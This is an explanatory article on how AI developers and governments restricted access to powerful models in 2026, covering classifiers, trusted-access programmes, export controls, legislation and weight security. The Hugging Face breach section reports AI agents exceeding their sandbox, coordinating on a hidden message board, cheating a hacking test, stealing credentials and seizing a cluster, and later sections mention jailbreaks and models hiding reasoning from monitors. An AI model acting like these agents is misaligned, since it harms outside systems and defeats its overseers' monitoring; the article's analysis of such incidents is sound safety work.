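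In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but they did better than specialised protein programs. This ability could help researchers develop gene therapies or help someone design a dangerous virus, and a classifier given only the user's question may be unable to distinguish the two purposes.

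The 5% figure is an average over all users, so it understates the effect on biologists. If 2% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers redirected all of them, those sessions would account for only two percentage points of the 5%, but a biologist paying for Fable 5 would get Opus 4.8 almost every time. Anthropic's announcement gave no separate figure for biologists.

In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Its protein designers estimated that Mythos 5 sped up parts of their work about tenfold. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, so they may be exaggerated. But if they are even roughly right, the users whom the safeguards sent back to the old model included the scientists who could benefit most from the new one.

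Anthropic acknowledged that the biology safeguards were too broad and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. It planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards, but not the cybersecurity ones, for a small number of life scientists, and promised to make the classifiers more precise.

Later in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models, and Anthropic eventually restored it. Claude Opus 5, a later public model, has looser cybersecurity rules. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, the model redirects cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 does, and Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of its training. Keeping dangerous skills out of a model leaves less for the classifiers to catch, although a model that is good at programming may pick up some of those skills anyway.

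### Trusted access programmes

By the autumn, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had programmes that gave selected security specialists more access than the public had. These programmes are a form of what Shevlane called structured access.

By May, Anthropic had started a Cyber Verification Program for professionals whose legitimate work triggered the safeguards on its ordinary models. On 6 October it merged the program with Glasswing. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include the company's most capable models. Glasswing's members moved to the level called Specialized Access. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts consider finding flaws faster useful, but think fixing them remains the bottleneck.

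An application process is fairer than the invitations that admitted the first Glasswing partners. It also admits many more trusted users, and each new account is another that a criminal could steal or a dishonest employee could abuse. Unlike LLaMA's leaked weights, though, a stolen account stops working once the provider closes it.

OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. Mierczuk and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.5 in their patching experiment under this programme's guardrails, and Opus 4.8 under those of Anthropic's verification programme. In June, OpenAI also announced Project Daybreak, in which it works with partners to find and patch flaws, much as Anthropic does in Glasswing.

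Google began with small, specialised models. On 21 July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, an existing model fine-tuned to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities. Because the technology is dual use, Google offered it only to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) notes that Google published neither its criteria for choosing them nor a date for a general release. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that in September Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash to the public and offered a related cybersecurity model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, through a new early-access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

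### Google's flagship models

Google then applied similar restrictions to its main models. It limited access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a page on a software review site, dates Argon's launch to two weeks before Carbon's and lists Argon as open to developers by the end of October. Developers therefore probably waited about two weeks, and four at most.

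Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, describing it as its strongest model and as good at finding security flaws, checking whether they could be exploited, and fixing them. A small group of cyber defenders got access first. Google planned to add trusted partners gradually through the Fairwind Program, and to give everyone else access "as soon as possible". It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release.

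Google began with a limited release of Gemini 4 Carbon to cybersecurity companies (Moon, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*). Thirteen days later, on 10 November, it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

### How long is long enough?

The table compares Google's and Anthropic's cases with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. All three developers were concerned about the same kind of ability, but they waited for different things.

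| Model | Why the developer held it back | Who got it first | Wait for the public | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Nine weeks, for a successor with safeguards | Safeguards that block the most dangerous answers |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Dual-use skill at finding flaws | Governments and trusted partners | No date given at launch | Nothing announced at launch |
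| GLM-5.3 | Unexpectedly good at finding and exploiting flaws | Vetted security partners, then API users | Two weeks for the weights | Partner testing, then wider API access |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Strong at finding flaws and checking whether they were exploitable | Some cyber defenders, then trusted partners | 13 days | No fixed date; "as soon as possible" |

Two weeks is little time to repair software. People who find a flaw customarily give its developer 90 days before publishing the details, or around 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to patch. If defenders had reported a flaw on 28 October, the day they received Carbon, it might have been patched by the public release, but most users would probably not have installed the patch. Even the nine weeks between Mythos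 Preview and Fable 5 were less than the customary 90 days.

How much this matters depends on the form of the release. Anthropic gave the public a hosted model whose classifiers covered hacking, so the unpatched flaws did not suddenly become easy for everyone to find. Google can also still tighten the rules for Carbon. Z.ai's two weeks mattered much more, because afterwards anyone could download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards. Maintainers still working through their reports could then no longer count on attackers having weaker tools.

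Waiting much longer might not have solved the problem, because other developers were catching up. On CyberGym, the best language models found fewer than 20% of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later. A developer that holds back a model in these conditions gains a few months at most, and the benefit depends on how many flaws people can fix in that time.

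Of the three companies, only Anthropic said from the start that release depended on safeguards. That is a better rule than a date, because safeguards can take longer than planned. But Anthropic itself decided when they were good enough, and it went ahead with the release knowing that the UK institute had made progress towards breaking them. It has been more cautious with the unrestricted version. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the later Mythos 5.1 also went only to a small set of vetted organisations.

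## Can a government decide who may use a model?

In June 2026, the US government overruled Anthropic's decision about who could use its strongest models. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using either. That law normally restricts the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

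Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

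Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Fable 5 stopped responding at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

Lutnick's letter named a danger but gave little evidence for it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and said it understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak.

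Researchers at Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud service, had found the jailbreak. They worded their requests so that Fable 5 pointed out several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's main objection was that Fable 5 added little risk beyond that of models already available. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same material. Every model Anthropic tried on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If these results are right, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere when Fable 5 was blocked. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a government that recalled a model for each one would stop nearly all new releases.

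Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials gave a different account. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. He told Congress in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. But Anthropic says the department's AI testing centre later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

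On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing organisations on a government list, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

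By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the flaws Amazon had reported when Anthropic tested it. The classifier may therefore have helped settle the dispute more than it hindered attackers.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs, and how easily others could find it. Officials and Anthropic had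 no such scale when they disagreed about Amazon's finding.

### How can using a model count as an export?

American law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If an engineer in Ohio shows an export-controlled design to a colleague from India who is on a work visa, this is a "deemed export" to India. The June order applied the same idea to the use of an AI model.

BIS used an "is-informed letter", a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress that these letters do not require those departments' formal approval, and that BIS had issued this one without review by other departments.

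*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines the legal basis and identifies several things the government had not done before, including treating a model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule had covered some models' weights, but the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it.

A larger step was to treat remote use as an export. A person in Toronto who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, and the weights do not move. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have that power.

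The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but it required a licence for people from every country. Mayer Brown thought the concern about foreign spies had a factual basis but found no precedent for such a broad restriction. A company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal powers. Lutnick withdrew the order before the end of the month, so the main legal questions remained open.

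The order was also hard for customers to apply. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, warns in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a deemed export can happen indirectly. An office tool might automatically send requests to a restricted model, so a foreign employee could use the model without knowing it.

### Why published weights are mostly out of reach

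The government could stop people using Fable 5 because Anthropic ran it for them. When weights are published, users can run the model without going through a provider. American export rules also generally don't cover information that is already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the January 2025 rule covered certain closed weights but excluded published ones.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 eleven weeks after the order against Anthropic. The developer was Chinese, and thousands of people soon had copies, so the US government could not have ended access to the model by issuing an order.

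Export law may still be useful before or around publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can work at the right chokepoints, though the developer has lost control once the weights are public. A government could, for example, try to stop an American company from uploading weights. Such an order would raise harder free speech questions than the Anthropic case did, because it would restrict publication.

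### The preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the government also influenced an OpenAI release, this time without a legal order. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

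The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. The company also used the time to check whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work.

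OpenAI's own policy did not require the restriction. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack. Sol did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. The company agreed to the request two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so it had recently seen what the government could do to a company that displeased it. GPT-5.6 became widely available in July.

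That month, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun deciding which organisations would get early access to future models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved companies' releases.

### A review procedure the public cannot read

The United States does have a standing procedure for reviewing models before release, though it is officially voluntary. President Donald Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how it should work:

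1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners.

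The 30 days come before the partners get access, so the public may have to wait longer. A draft of the order had allowed 90 days. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives objected that this would slow releases. The order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing AI models.

Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether companies that followed it could share models with other governments. Some details have leaked, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt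 lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt open models.

The word "voluntary" also needs some qualification. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that BIS could restrict the spread of a company's models if the company ignored the procedure, and that developers now knew this. For similar reasons, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A company can refuse to take part, but it has to consider whether it will then receive a letter like Anthropic's.

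### What laws require before a release

The European Union and California have written their rules into public statutes. Neither makes a developer ask permission before releasing a model.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Developers that choose to take part |
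| Main duties | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data; for the most powerful models, also risk tests, security and reports of serious incidents | A report on each new model and reports of serious incidents; large companies must also publish a safety framework | Early government access and a joint choice of partners |
| Open models | Exempt from some documentation, unless they are among the most powerful | No special exemption | Reportedly exempt |
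| Power to stop a release | The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation | None in the order itself |

The EU's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company that publishes the weights of a leading model has the same safety duties as one that hosts it. A small research group can still use the exemption to publish a modest model with little paperwork, but not under a licence that allows only research.

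The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Its power to recall a model would work well against a hosted service but poorly against published weights, because the Commission could not retrieve downloaded copies.

California's law, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. A large developer can choose its own safeguards but must publish them and may be fined for not following them. Companies that withhold a model must also explain in their frameworks how they protect the weights from theft. New York has passed a frontier-model law too.

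Congress has not agreed on a national AI law. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would create federal rules and temporarily override some state AI laws. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft legislation, and Politico published the confidential text in October. The Next Web reported that month that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

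Under this test, the government would probably have lost the Fable 5 case if a judge had accepted Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same things. A court hearing would protect companies from hasty orders, but "imminent" is a hard standard to meet when a technology's dangers may become clear only after release. If a company were about to publish weights, a judge who waited until catastrophe was close could be too late to prevent it.

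### Should governments have this power?

A developer has money at stake in every release, so it is poorly placed to judge alone whether its model is safe. Biologists in the United States, similarly, may not take part in approving their own experiments. Governments also know things about foreign spies and criminals that companies do not, and they can apply one rule to every competitor. A common rule would help with the defector problem, since a careful company would no longer lose ground by waiting. Anthropic, a developer, says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

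Controlling a model too little or too much can do serious harm. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes officials as trying to avoid both mistakes, since too little control can give adversaries military abilities. The June order did harm by controlling too much. Mythos 5's users, who were defenders looking for flaws in important software, lost access for two weeks. Access was then partly restored, but only for American organisations, although Anthropic had just extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries.

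Many critics object less to the power than to how the government used it. Roytburg and Nolan report the concern that a system with no published criteria and no appeal lets officials discriminate between companies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules". In the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that policy was being made through private letters to individual companies. Secrecy about the tests is easier to defend, because a detailed test of hacking skills could help attackers, but that risk does not explain why the rules for choosing trusted partners have to be secret too.

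Another weakness, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA director both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that government-funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI companies, should assess the standards, and that the government should publish its criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take more time, but these centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. The government would still make the final decisions.

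Secret rules may also favour large companies. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small company cannot prepare for a test it has not seen or hire the staff to negotiate over it. The reported exemption for open models would spare some small developers this problem, but it would also exempt the releases that nobody can reverse, which is odd on safety grounds. Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

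American control over access also affects allies. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argues that countries cut off from the best American models have a strong incentive to build their own or turn to less restrictive suppliers. An essay in Lawfare also rejects the assumption that denying models to others keeps the United States ahead. Few countries could build a model like Mythos 5 soon, but a company abroad that lost access to Fable 5 in June could download GLM-5.3 by the end of August.

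The US government also asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 with only brief access, so excluding it would have deprived American developers of a useful warning.

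## Is a model contained if it stays inside the company?

A developer that keeps a model from the public still has to protect it on its own computers. Thieves may copy the weights, and employees may leak them or misuse the model. Intruders can get in through a supplier's software. Customers with hosted access can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. The model can also do damage during a test or ordinary work inside the company. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible.

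### RAND's five security levels

Security researchers often describe protection against theft with a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker each would probably stop. As in biosafety, each level includes the precautions of the one below.

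| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A second proof of identity at login, a record of who had access, basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by several people for sensitive work; decoys for intruders |
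| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; no unauthorised devices; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; supervision of everyone with access; protection for executives |

RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it expects skilled attackers to get past some of them. For instance, an employee already has a password, and a state's hackers may know of unreported software flaws.

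Large model weights take longer to steal if the hardware limits how much data can leave each day. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take nearly three years. A popular service would need a higher limit, since a billion words a day come to about six gigabytes, but even at that rate the theft would take more than five months. These figures are illustrative, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are worthwhile. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would interfere with legitimate work.

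The experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a limit in the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Opinions differed most about the top two levels. A few experts thought SL3 was enough against anyone, and a few thought no defence would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a detailed standard for that level, has since appeared. It specifies what a secure data centre would need but does not show that anyone has built one.

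The higher security levels conflict with using the model. At SL5, all weights stay on the isolated network unless the company needs them to run a service, and RAND thought more research was needed before such a service could meet the standard. The levels also cover only the theft or copying of weights, so an employee with proper access at a company that had reached SL5 could still use the model to plan a crime.

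### Where do the leading companies stand?

Leading developers do not seem to publish their RAND security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI about protecting data centres and weights, said this information was not public. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which would fail SL2.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has a similar aim to RAND's SL3, but it doesn't cover sophisticated insiders. RAND counts insiders among the main threats at SL3, so a company that meets ASL-3 may fall short of SL3.

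### Employees, suppliers and customers

In October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that month that OpenAI had seen no sign of access to model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng.

Securing a model's weights does not keep its abilities from spreading if a rival learns how to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the methods that make AI systems better, which exist in documents, code and people's memories as well as on servers. An employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation, and a hidden microphone could pick them up, though it would be a poor way to steal a terabyte of model weights. The report lists 44 ways of obtaining such knowledge and proposes a separate set of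 five levels for protecting it.

Anthropic had an intrusion in the same month. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on a computer by themselves.

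According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that the researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes, pay and job-offer details, and internal messages. Anthropic said they did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

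According to Abdullahi, Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed normal research standards. If Anthropic is right about how limited the access was, it succeeded in keeping its business systems separate from the model weights. Stolen personnel data can still help a later attacker, for example by showing which employees to bribe or impersonate.

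Distillation requires only a hosted model's answers to many questions, so an attacker can do it without breaking in. RAND lists distillation as a method of attack and, at SL3, recommends limiting how much any one account can use the model. Attackers can get around such a limit by spreading their requests across accounts. Training Alpaca took 52,000 examples, which someone with 1,000 accounts could collect by asking 52 questions from each. Developers therefore also need to look for patterns across accounts. Fable 5 has a classifier for detecting distillation attempts.

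Keeping a model inside the company prevents outsiders from distilling it, because they cannot use it. Its abilities may still reach the public through the company's own products. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic heavily used Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called "Model 2" internally, partly to generate data. If Anthropic trains later public models on such data, those models may gain some of the unreleased model's abilities.

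### The Hugging Face breach

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of what its models did. In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. One of them, which it calls Internal Model 1, was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran many agents based on these models on isolated virtual computers. In many of the tests, the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with each other.

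In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security investigation into a system that the agents had overloaded, but its leaders did not know about the message board. Staff rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages. They then resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

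Over the next few days, the agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they continued because they had read online that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

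Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the activity was unethical. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems outside its task, but it went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords or digital keys). The company found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models or datasets on its site. It was still checking whether the breach had affected partners' or customers' data.

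OpenAI later added that the agents had obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, had also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Meanwhile, agents had taken full control of a research cluster at OpenAI itself. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or its customers' data.

OpenAI found the agents through its security monitoring only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that outside researchers traced the activity back to May, when agents had already hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for flaws in the site. OpenAI's timeline also records forbidden internet access on 26 May, more than six weeks before the main breach. Like many laboratory accidents, this was partly a failure of procedure,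 because some staff had seen a warning sign but the people who could have acted on it had not.

### Weaker safeguards inside than outside

The models in these tests ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to find out what the models could do and how much protection a released version would need. It later built a test of how often a model tries to break into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With the standard instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, these attempts could become more than a hundred times less frequent.

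OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting. These monitors covered much of the company's other internal work but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring.

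In this case, a model that stayed inside the company was less restricted than one the public could use. Developers cannot entirely avoid this problem, because they have to test a model without its safeguards to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights. Such tests need strong containment.

*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cybersecurity tests. They included attempts to create fake identities online and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. Without the number of tests, it is hard to tell how often this happens, but the incidents show that choosing a model's users carefully is not enough if the model takes actions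 that none of them requested. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that models got out of isolated test environments.

After the breach, OpenAI quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1 and paused reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training that rewards successful results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning when it trains or tests models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. After a very serious alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

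This monitoring works only if a model's written reasoning shows what the model is doing. In December 2026, the UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what they reveal in their reasoning when testers ask them to. OpenAI's new safeguard may therefore become less reliable as its models improve.

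### Should future models stay inside?

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could ever release their strongest models safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes internal debates at both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

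The sources gave two main technical reasons. Reinforcement learning makes models more capable, but it also rewards them for cheating if the cheating goes unnoticed. The most advanced models had also sometimes hidden their reasoning from monitors or misrepresented it.

Most of this comes from unnamed people describing models that outsiders cannot examine. A commenter on Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) suspected that calling the models too dangerous was a way to advertise them, as critics had said about GPT-2. The suspicion is reasonable, but Internal Model 1 had broken into another company, which is much stronger evidence of danger than there was for GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI had found no clear misuse.

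*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) describes three options that employees were debating. The companies could keep future models for internal use, offer outsiders narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful models. Neither company had announced that it would adopt any of them.

Restricting a model to internal use would stop the public from misusing it and customers from distilling it, but it would not protect the weights from theft or prevent another breach like the one at Hugging Face. It might also weaken a company's reasons for developing safeguards. Anthropic spent months working on classifiers before it offered Fable 5 to the public, and a company with no plans to release a model would be under less commercial pressure to do such work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't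 make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models.

A narrower product would let the public share some of the benefits. For example, a company could sell a service that looks for new medicines, without letting customers send the model any request they like. This would be a strict form of structured access. But the full model would still exist inside the company and need the same protection as before.

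A company that does not train a model has nothing that can be stolen or escape, but others may train one anyway. According to Fortune (2026), Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, even though researchers have no reliable way to make these systems pursue the goals people intend. Marks also observed that more senior employees were more worried.

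Both companies have tried smaller steps. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. That month, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. OpenAI had released a version called GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow later releases.

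### Who checks a model that only its developer can use?

A company that keeps its best model to itself also has abilities that nobody else does. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. A company can publish a proof for everyone's benefit, but it could also secretly use a strong model against competitors, critics or governments. Mills reports that some employees feared their executives would put profits before safety. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry already cover misuse by a company's own chief executive.

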